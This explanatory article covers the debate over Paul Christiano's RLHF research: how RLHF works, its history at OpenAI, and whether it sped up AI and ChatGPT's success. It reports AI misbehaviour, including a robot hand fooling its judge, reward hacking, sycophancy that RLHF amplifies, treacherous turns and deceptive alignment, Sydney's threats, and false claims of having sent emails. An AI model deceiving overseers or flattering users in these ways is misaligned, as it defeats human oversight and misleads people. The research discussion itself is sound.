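# Paul Christiano's "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research" and the debate over whether alignment work speeds up AI

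## What was Christiano's RLHF work, and why was he accused of speeding up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. OpenAI used it to turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into ChatGPT, the chatbot released on 30 November 2022. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, is an alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. On 25 January 2023 he published "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research", defending his work from 2017 to 2020. Critics in his field argued that RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano answered that the speed-up was small and that alignment research had needed the work.

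### How RLHF works

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, also called imitation learning, in which people supply example answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

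RLHF usually begins with a model that has already had some of this training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the rest in three steps, which the researchers applied to summaries of Reddit posts. First, the model writes several summaries of a post, and paid workers pick the better of each pair they are shown. Next, the researchers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that reads a post and a summary and gives a single score. Then they adjust the first model by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so that its summaries score higher. They can then collect comparisons of the new summaries and repeat the process.

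A comparison yields a winner and no score, so the second step needs a rule connecting the two. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took theirs from a statistical model of 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

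The formula uses only the gap between the scores, as with Elo ratings in chess. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. If the worker picks A, the training error is −ln 0.73, about 0.31; if the worker picks B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Either way, the training step raises the chosen option's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the formula had rated that choice unlikely. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best fit the choices people made.

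The third step has a trap in it. The reward model only approximates what people like, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$\text{reward}(y) = r(y) - \beta\,\bigl[\ln p_{\text{new}}(y) - \ln p_{\text{old}}(y)\bigr]$$

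Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for a reply $y$ to a given prompt, $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ are the chances that the original model and the model in training give that reply, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A reply that the new model gives far more often than the old one did loses part of its reward. The best possible model under this rule gives each reply its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If A scores one point higher than B, as before, training with $\beta$ at 1 should multiply A's odds against B by about 2.7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the factor is about 22,000. When they dropped the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful prose, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily!".

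Supervised fine-tuning needs none of this, and one set of example answers can train any number of models. But as Stiennon and colleagues point out, it treats every departure from the examples in the same way, whether the model has invented a fact or picked another synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate the bad examples along with the good ones. In *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on the website Arbital, Christiano also objected that a system trained on human answers has to answer as a human would, even where a stiff, formulaic reply would be clearer or where it ought to admit ignorance. Scoring the system's own answers removes that constraint. Christiano and his critics later disagreed about, among other things, how much the difference between the two methods matters in practice.

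### From robots to summaries

Christiano first wrote about RLHF in a 2015 Arbital essay. The essay already contains the main idea, which is to train an evaluator to predict human ratings because the ratings themselves are too expensive to collect in bulk. Christiano says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought human evaluations were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI.

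Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting cautiously, by testing RLHF with simulated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, persuaded him to use feedback from real people from the start. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the game score or other built-in reward from the learning system. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better clip in each pair.

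On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, the system matched or beat ordinary training in some games but fell well short in others, and it never cleared the first level of Qbert. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between tasks are weak evidence. The experiments each took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that labour for an Atari run cost about as much as computing, at about $36 on the US minimum wage compared with $25.

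They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a clumsier flip. *Learning from human preferences* also reported a failure that alignment researchers still bring up. A robot hand meant to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person judging the clip.

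Applying RLHF to language was the obvious next step, but progress was slow. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT models, built a prototype on an LSTM, a kind of network that the transformer soon displaced. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then and also thought language models were the most important place to study RLHF, started a larger team in 2018. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of that year. He later estimated that his schedules had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

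The team's 2019 paper used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For stylistic tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, 5,000 human judgements were enough to make raters prefer the tuned model's text to the original's more than 85% of the time. For summaries, even after 60,000 judgements, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a warning sign. Copying is an easy way to be accurate and is also easy to check, so hurried workers may have been rewarding it.

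When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and tried summarisation again with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters. The resulting 2020 paper used nearly 65,000 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labour. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by supervised fine-tuning.

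That gap is large, but the comparison is with imitating whatever summaries Reddit users happened to write. Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford the fairer test, in which skilled people would spend the same effort writing good examples to imitate. They also found that optimising too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse, until the model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

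Christiano says the 2020 method was polished enough to seem ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe ended up leading that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the alignment team. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP that December, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, working on ways to align future machine learning systems. ChatGPT came out nearly two years after he left OpenAI.

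### A first step towards something else

Christiano did not consider RLHF a solution to alignment. Since 2015, he had thought the simplest plausible strategy was for people to evaluate an AI system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system on those evaluations. He expected the simple version to run into trouble because people often cannot tell whether an action will turn out well, and because a system might behave well under evaluation until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn.

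Christiano was interested in methods meant to deal with such difficulties. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide questions too hard to settle unaided. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which the training signal for a hard problem comes from combining solutions to easier subproblems. Both methods require a system to learn from scarce, costly judgements, and in 2017 nobody had shown that a large neural network could do even a basic version of this. He worked on RLHF partly to make these later methods possible and partly to get other researchers interested in them.

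Papers from the time support Christiano's account of his motive, which would otherwise be fair to suspect because he gave it in 2023, after the method had become famous and controversial. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues named amplification and debate among the reasons for their experiments. In the 2020 paper, the team said it was particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate a model's output.

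### The charge before January 2023

The same papers show why critics were uneasy. Ziegler and colleagues called learning from human judgements of language important "both from a capability and safety perspective". The 2020 paper described its techniques as generic, usable for any task where people can judge the output. A company would also want a small model whose output people prefer to that of a model ten times its size, because small models cost less to run.

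The accusation is that RLHF sped up AI by making language models easier to sell. A raw language model does not reliably do what the customer asks, and RLHF fixes much of that problem. Sales and investment then rise, and the money pays for larger models sooner, which leaves alignment researchers less time before AI becomes dangerous. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) discusses side effects of this kind as capabilities externalities, which are increases in general AI capability, or in the money and effort behind it, that result from research meant to improve safety.

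Showing that Christiano's RLHF work contributed to AI progress does not show how much it mattered. That depends on the counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much sooner powerful AI arrives than it would have if nobody had done the work. If Christiano's team produced a method two years before someone else would have, powerful AI might still arrive only slightly earlier, because it also depends on many other things, such as chips, data, money and other people's ideas.

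People were making the commercial argument well before ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled making it for about two years, to Christiano among others. Christiano, as Habryka hesitantly remembered it, had replied that if poor training on human preferences were holding back sales, people whose job was to make AI profitable would already have been working on the problem. There was some evidence that OpenAI's products could spur competitors on. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that releasing GPT-3 and selling access to it had drawn attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit". That was one employee's impression, and in March 2026 Hilton added that he no longer held many of the opinions in the post.

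John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a harsher accusation in the discussion under Hilton's post. He called all RLHF work basically capabilities work, and said it made alignment harder because it rewards a model for hiding bad behaviour from the people rating it. Unlike the commercial complaint, this one would apply even if RLHF had never made money. Wentworth also accused the researchers of giving lip service to alignment. He withdrew only that accusation, and apologised for it, after Christiano described how OpenAI staff had weighed the risks of a related project before starting it.

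In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was asked why safety-minded people worked on human feedback at all. She had just argued that training powerful AI on human feedback alone would probably end with AI systems taking over, and she noted that Christiano and many others who had worked on RLHF agreed. She replied that human feedback was still better than fully automated rewards, such as winning games or predicting text, and that it was good to get laboratories out of the habit of using those. She added that debate and similar schemes needed working human feedback to build on, and that researchers needed a realistic baseline to measure them against. These reasons mainly justified work already done, and Cotra thought safety researchers should not spend much more time refining plain human feedback.

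In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research asked whether RLHF work had done massive net harm by making AI easier to sell. Shlegeris, who had written the amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, said he was unsure. He found it quite plausible that the work had noticeably sped up AI compared with what would have happened without it. He thought this was probably bad, though he was less sure of that than the typical LessWrong commenter. He was mildly favourable towards the early papers, since people would need to learn the technique at some point and an early start would leave it more mature by the time it mattered. But he did not normally recommend doing or funding further work to make RLHF more efficient, and he thought that anyone who did such work should keep it private, or at least not advertise the results to raise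 money.

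## What did Christiano say the work achieved for alignment?

Shlegeris mildly approved of the early RLHF papers. A few weeks later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano credited them with more. He argued that researchers cannot get far with hard alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions, that more ambitious methods reuse RLHF's parts, and that building RLHF taught people how to turn a proposal into a working system.

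### The case for starting with the simple method

Christiano thought alignment should advance as most fields do, by solving real problems one at a time. He argued that few outsiders would care about a warning that RLHF might work for everyday purposes but would fail on some speculative problem if nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem. Even fewer would care if existing models misbehaved in plainer ways.

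He thought alignment researchers needed the working system too. They could argue plausibly about how RLHF would eventually fail, but they would learn more by building and studying it. He also thought the field took weak arguments too seriously. Some older work made sense only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback. His example, in the comments under the post, was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from indirect evidence such as their behaviour. Its main advantage was making better use of scarce data, and he expected it to infer people's preferences less accurately than RLHF. That advantage mattered much less once a simulated robot could learn from 700 comparisons.

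Christiano argued that RLHF work could be reused in debate and recursive reward modelling, which build directly on it. He considered both methods plausible ways to align mildly superhuman systems. In recursive reward modelling, people use RLHF to train AI assistants on tasks that people can judge. The assistants then help people judge harder tasks, which provides feedback for training the next system.

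Christiano's point about practical skill was partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, who often dismissed plans as too complicated to work. Christiano said that some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers overcome most such difficulties in small steps. He also argued that an alignment community that avoided everything useful to industry might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to implement its own ideas.

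Christiano did not think every improvement to RLHF helped with alignment. He thought researchers should be able to say which important failure their work addresses, and he described four kinds of work that he thought would meet this standard. The first deals with failures so rare or costly that a model must avoid them without having seen similar cases in training. The second aims for correct answers where the people judging cannot easily check them, for instance by giving the judges better tools. The third fixes cases in which a model apparently knows something but does not say it, including ordinary falsehoods. The fourth creates small laboratory versions of the dangerous failures, such as a treacherous turn against a weak overseer.

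One commenter doubted that these laboratory versions would be both safe and informative. The commenter argued that researchers can learn about a dangerous model from a small one only if the small one gets its abilities in a similar way, and that building such a model may itself advance AI. Christiano answered that the model in the experiment needs a motive more than any special ability, since a weak model under a weaker overseer can have the same reason to bide its time as a strong model under a strong overseer. He thought a demonstration of this would be extremely compelling to most machine learning researchers.

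### Too early by a factor of a hundred

In the same comments, Christiano said the argument he found most convincing against his work's impact was that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He conceded that researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work better with small models.

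This weakens the argument about reuse most. RLHF is worth little as a component of later methods until someone can build those methods, and Christiano also believed that others would have developed it by the time it mattered commercially. When a commenter said that such inevitability made his work neutral at best, he replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters a great deal. That is true in general, but developing RLHF sooner is worth less if the next step has to wait for bigger models anyway.

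The case for building basic solutions first holds up better, because even small models trained with RLHF gave researchers real failures to study, such as the summariser that learned to copy. The concession does remove the idea that starting early on RLHF would mean starting equally early on its successors. It hardly affects the value of the experience engineers gained, since people can learn to run a human feedback project whether or not debate works yet.

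### Does RLHF hide problems?

Christiano's post considers the objection that RLHF "covers up problems", which is Wentworth's complaint that it rewards a model for hiding bad behaviour. Christiano agreed that RLHF removes behaviour that looks bad and can miss bad behaviour that looks fine. But he argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results. He also thought RLHF made realistic failures easier to produce, because a model that learns from an overseer can also learn to mislead the overseer.

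A second version of the complaint is that RLHF gives developers a false sense of security. Christiano thought this was too optimistic about developers. He expected that without RLHF they would patch the same faults in cruder ways, or adopt RLHF later, rather than look for a more fundamental solution.

His reply works for a researcher who is looking for hidden failures and has a better judge available, but it offers less to a company whose best judges are already doing the training. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) pointed out that developers usually test a reward model by training a second model on it and asking people to rate the result. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail together. Even with unlimited time, people checking a model's summaries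 missed more than half of the critical errors in an experiment by Saunders and others, which Casper and colleagues cite.

### Is imitation safer?

Other critics preferred supervised fine-tuning, or steering a base model with carefully written prompts and no fine-tuning at all. Christiano thought RLHF was probably no more dangerous than these alternatives for equally useful models, though he was unsure and suspected that the differences were small. He did grant that imitation has a simple advantage, because a model that copies people will not deliberately do what those people would not do, while a model pursuing reward may find a creative and harmful way to get it.

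The longest exchange on this point was with a commenter called Jozdien, who argued in favor of base models. A base model learns to predict real text, so its output reflects a roughly accurate picture of the world. RLHF changes that picture. Real conversations are often rude, so a model trained to make them polite must in effect predict a world like ours but with nicer people. Jozdien feared that this would change the model's other concepts unpredictably, and that the model would become less trustworthy just when people needed it for hard tasks. Jozdien also thought RLHF pushed the model toward imitating characters who pursue goals, and such characters tend to want to preserve themselves.

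Christiano replied that nearly all the differences Jozdien described come from supervised fine-tuning. He could not see what safety a model loses when it predicts demonstrations written in a laboratory instead of text from the internet, and said the idea seemed like "magical thinking". A base model also needs some steering to do useful work, and he thought some of the prompts that might provide it, such as telling the model that a future AI wrote the text, were far more dangerous. He worried instead about a model choosing actions that disempower people because those actions earn high reward. Jozdien agreed that the argument also applied to supervised fine-tuning, but was more worried about RLHF, mainly because developers seemed likely to scale it up.

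Given that agreement, Jozdien's argument offers little reason to prefer imitation over RLHF, though it may still favour a base model that nobody has fine-tuned. Another commenter tried to make that case more precise by imagining two models. The first is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward from a probe that checks the model's internal activity for signs of truthfulness. The second learns only to copy the first one's answers. The two give identical answers, but only the first was under pressure to develop internal activity that fools the probe. The example shows that training can make a measuring tool unreliable when people later want to use it. Ordinary RLHF scores only the text, though, so it does not put this particular pressure on the model's internal activity.

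### The example that was not RLHF

Jozdien's main evidence was mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time even when many answers would be acceptable. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) had documented it in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. When asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that there is no one answer, often giving each successive word a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, turned the answers into nonsense before they became varied.

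Janus blamed RLHF for mode collapse, including in the post's original title. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF, and Janus added a correction and an apology. OpenAI later explained that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Human judgements had therefore shaped the model, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning. A commenter pointed this out to Jozdien, who answered that RLHF causes mode collapse too.

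There is evidence that RLHF makes a model's output less varied. Janus's post relays Christiano's story about an OpenAI model that he and his colleagues had trained too hard to produce cheerful text. Whatever the prompt, it steered the story to a wedding party. But in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, Conmy (2023) tried some of Janus's prompts on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, and the fixation on the number 97 disappeared. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently give more varied answers than its fine-tuned versions. Conmy suggested that RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model might protect variety.

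A commenter replied that Conmy's measure, the spread of probabilities over the next word, would miss the wedding parties, since a model can vary every sentence and still end each story at one. The same commenter found that text-davinci-003 persisted in writing rhyming verse far more than its predecessor did. Conmy agreed that the effect was hard to measure and had not meant to deny that it exists. Fine-tuning of either kind can make a model repetitive, but this falls far short of showing that RLHF has damaged its understanding of the world.

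### Can the approach work at all?

The most sweeping objection is that no amount of human evaluation will align a very capable system, so a first step in that direction is worthless and may mislead people about how hard the problem is. Christiano said that if this were true, most of the benefits he had listed would not be real. He did not think his critics had shown it, because almost all their arguments apply to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. The arguments also depend on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to serve a different goal that it would pursue later. He regarded the chance of this arising despite simple countermeasures as an open empirical question. He wrote that the existing arguments made it plausible but could not justify 90% confidence as opposed to 50%. The critics also had to assume that nobody would fundamentally improve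 RLHF.

This is a fairly modest defence of trying, since even odds of deceptive alignment would be alarming. Six months later, Casper and colleagues made the objection more precise. Their survey, written when GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat were current, separates problems that better practice could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones, which call for a different method or additional safeguards. They counted mode collapse as solvable. The fundamental problems included people's inability to judge difficult work, how easily a model can mislead them, and reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

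Christiano's answer to such problems was debate and similar methods. Casper and colleagues think that AI help for the judges may ease these problems but cannot fully remove them, because someone must first make sure that the assisting AI is aligned.

### Sycophancy as a test

One of the failures in the survey was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that RLHF could make sycophancy worse, but that it was unclear how much of it RLHF caused. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF makes it worse.

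Their analysis starts from the rule that the best possible model under RLHF multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take a user with a false belief and a model with only two replies, one that agrees and one that corrects. After training, the odds are

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{agree})}{p_{\text{new}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(\text{agree})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{correct})} \times e^{[r(\text{agree}) - r(\text{correct})]/\beta}$$

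If the original model agrees 30% of the time, the agreeing reply scores one point higher than the correction, and $\beta$ is 1, training raises agreement to 54%. If the correction scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14%. If the original model has accurate information and agrees only 1% of the time, agreement stays below 3% after training, even when the agreeing reply scores one point higher. With many possible replies, the calculation uses the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing replies and among corrections, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough to raise agreement.

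Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour sycophantic replies. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. A model that had gone through full RLHF was also more sycophantic than its supervised counterpart.

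The experiment supports Christiano's claim that researchers can produce such failures and study them. Shapira and colleagues could inspect the reward models directly and predict where optimisation would do harm. They also derived a correction, a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, but they did not test it, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. The critics also have a point. The researchers could recognise sycophancy because they had chosen questions with known answers. Raters who share a user's mistake would prefer the reply that agrees with it, and the developer would see a satisfied rater and a high score. The experiment also has no bearing on deceptive alignment, because a model can flatter people without having a hidden goal.

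*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes the pessimistic view further. It argues that sycophancy is built into preference training because a choice between two replies cannot show whether the rater found one truer or merely more agreeable, and that more data of the same kind will not help. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, and the claim fits poorly with the finding that the reward models did not favour agreement on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues do agree that the fault lies more in people's preferences than in the reward model's copy of them. They take this as support for training that relies less on raw human judgement, and cite debate as one such method.

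## Did RLHF make ChatGPT succeed, and how much did it speed up AI?

Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. Habryka replied in the comments that he was very confused to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed most of that to RLHF.

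### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

RLHF was not the only difference. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 podcast interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that OpenAI built it on GPT-3.5, a newer base model that finished training in early 2022 and was good at both language and code. The team also trained ChatGPT on conversations, while OpenAI's earlier products were trained to follow single instructions.

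Christiano thought that the move to conversation and a website that anyone could use both mattered more to ChatGPT's success than RLHF. The public had also not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so many people found out at once. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning on good dialogues.

Christiano's evidence came from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both were built on the GPT-3.5 base, but only 003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, had RLHF. He had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested 003 was a real but modest improvement over 002. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days agreed, and said the big step had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002. Another commenter, who had run small Turing tests on 002 with poor results, very quickly found ChatGPT better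 at dialogue.

Comparing 002 with 003 tests only the effect of the reward model and reinforcement learning, not human feedback in general, because human ratings had already shaped 002. The earlier improvement from GPT-3 to 002 combines the effect of tuning with that of a better base model. OpenAI also warned that its models might differ in their training data, which could explain some of the difference between 002 and 003.

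Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran a better-controlled test. This is the InstructGPT paper, and Christiano and Schulman are among its authors. The team started every version from the same GPT-3. Contractors supplied example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. On requests from customers whose data the team had not used in training, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to

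- plain GPT-3, 85% of the time;
- GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt containing examples, 71% of the time;
- GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning only, about 73% of the time.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation, at least in its simplest form, works "nearly as well". The RLHF model did benefit from more human labour, since it learned from rankings as well as example answers. The supervised model also learned only from human demonstrations, without the highly rated model outputs used to train 002, which may be why people saw a smaller gap between 002 and 003. And even if raters prefer one model's replies three times out of four, customers might still be willing to pay for the other.

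The choice of examples mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on OpenAI's own 13,000 prompts. The public collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, while more than half of the customers' requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing. Knowing what its customers were asking for would have helped OpenAI with or without reinforcement learning.

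### Could supervised fine-tuning have been enough?

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Zhou, Liu and colleagues published *LIMA*, which tested how well supervised fine-tuning could work with very good data. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Raters judged its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, and those of GPT-4 in 43%. This supports Christiano, although LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so the result does not isolate the effect of the training method.

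Developers have nonetheless kept reinforcement learning and expanded it. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how training moved from InstructGPT's single sequence of steps to the many rounds of RLHF that closed labs used in 2024. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of post-training. Much of this newer training rewards answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so its success is little evidence about the value of human feedback. In his course slides on RLHF, Nathan Lambert credits reinforcement learning with making models more flexible and engaging, but still recommends supervised fine-tuning as the foundation.

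Schulman's answer falls between Christiano's and Habryka's. Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", but probably not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to fit, because it may not be capable of producing them. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs, train on the results and repeat, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. That could have got "pretty close", but it would not have been trivial.

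Schulman also said that OpenAI could have come decently close to ChatGPT by putting a chat interface on the instruction-following model it had released shortly before, which was already trained with RLHF. That model wrote good poetry but was worse at facts and at knowing its own limits. The chat format helped with this, partly because data labellers had a clear idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, and he recalled that about 30 examples were enough to correct this.

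In a 2023 interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, Schulman said the public's enthusiasm had surprised him. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested ChatGPT liked it, but none raved about it, and OpenAI's staff were more excited about GPT-4, which had already finished training. He thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made things up a little less. Both the interface and the training make a model easier to use, so his explanation is consistent with RLHF contributing to the success, but it does not suggest that RLHF alone produced it.

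### The argument over Sydney

Two weeks after Christiano's post, Microsoft began offering a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which became known by its internal code name, Sydney, sent threats to some users and declarations of love to a *New York Times* reporter. In a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned a version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Gwern later added that the guess had turned out to be right.

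Habryka treated Sydney as a test of how well a company could do with the next best method to RLHF. He called the product "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but doubted it, and offered to bet that more supervised training would still leave failures much worse than ChatGPT's.

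Schulman's account of GPT-4 gives another reason for caution. OpenAI first tuned GPT-4 with the methods of its instruction-following team, which it regarded as its main reinforcement learning effort. Schulman said the results were sometimes amazing, but that the model also hallucinated a lot and occasionally gave "pretty unhinged outputs". So a powerful new model could misbehave even after OpenAI's own RLHF process. "Unviable" also seems too strong, since many users complained that Microsoft had made the chatbot useless by limiting conversations to five turns.

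One commenter suggested a way to reconcile Sydney with the modest difference between 002 and 003. RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but prevent more of its bad ones, which are what most worry a company deciding whether to release a product. This is plausible, but the InstructGPT paper offers only mixed support. On prompts likely to draw out offensive text, the supervised model was the least toxic, but raters also liked it least, perhaps because its replies were very short or broken. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

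The evidence suggests that RLHF made the models noticeably better and that OpenAI would have had to work harder without it. Even without RLHF, though, the new base model, the conversational training and the free website would probably have made a popular product.

### Would someone else have done it?

Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, others might soon have developed it without Christiano's team. Christiano believed they would have. He pointed to Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good.

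Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted it, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's interview with Manke supports Christiano's doubt. Schulman said that an AI takeover was something to be very careful about but quite unlikely, and that the arguments for danger from models trained to win a reader's approval were "a little far-fetched".

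The same interview also supports Habryka on a different point. Schulman named Christiano's 2017 paper as the first version of RLHF that resembled OpenAI's current method. He said he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" after the work on summaries, around the time GPT-3 finished training. He was taking up a method that colleagues had already gotten to work, though he might have invented something similar himself.

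Habryka wanted to see examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's. He said that in the 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up an RLHF team was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. The gap was actually nearly 2.5 years, from mid-2020 to November 2022. The longer gap strengthens his argument that others would not have readily replaced Christiano's team, since competitors had an extra year to copy a published method. But it weakens his claim that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because OpenAI also had an extra year to improve everything else.

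DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF and described it in September 2022. But Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, was one of its senior researchers, so Sparrow is a poor example of independent discovery. Google's Meena and LaMDA were more independent and show that others were working on chat, but they didn't use RLHF, and Schulman remembered them as more for fun than for practical work.

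Other researchers had also been using human feedback as a reward. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work on translation, dialogue and story writing, some of it older than Christiano's 2017 paper. The basic idea was therefore available, and companies spending billions on language models probably would not have ignored it for long. Still, the published method spread slowly, which suggests a delay of more than a few months, though the evidence doesn't give a precise figure.

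### How much is $10 billion?

Christiano at first found Habryka's figure of $10 billion unreasonable. He listed other things that affect investment in AI, such as the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and the surprising success of the transformer. He argued that if each had so large an effect, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

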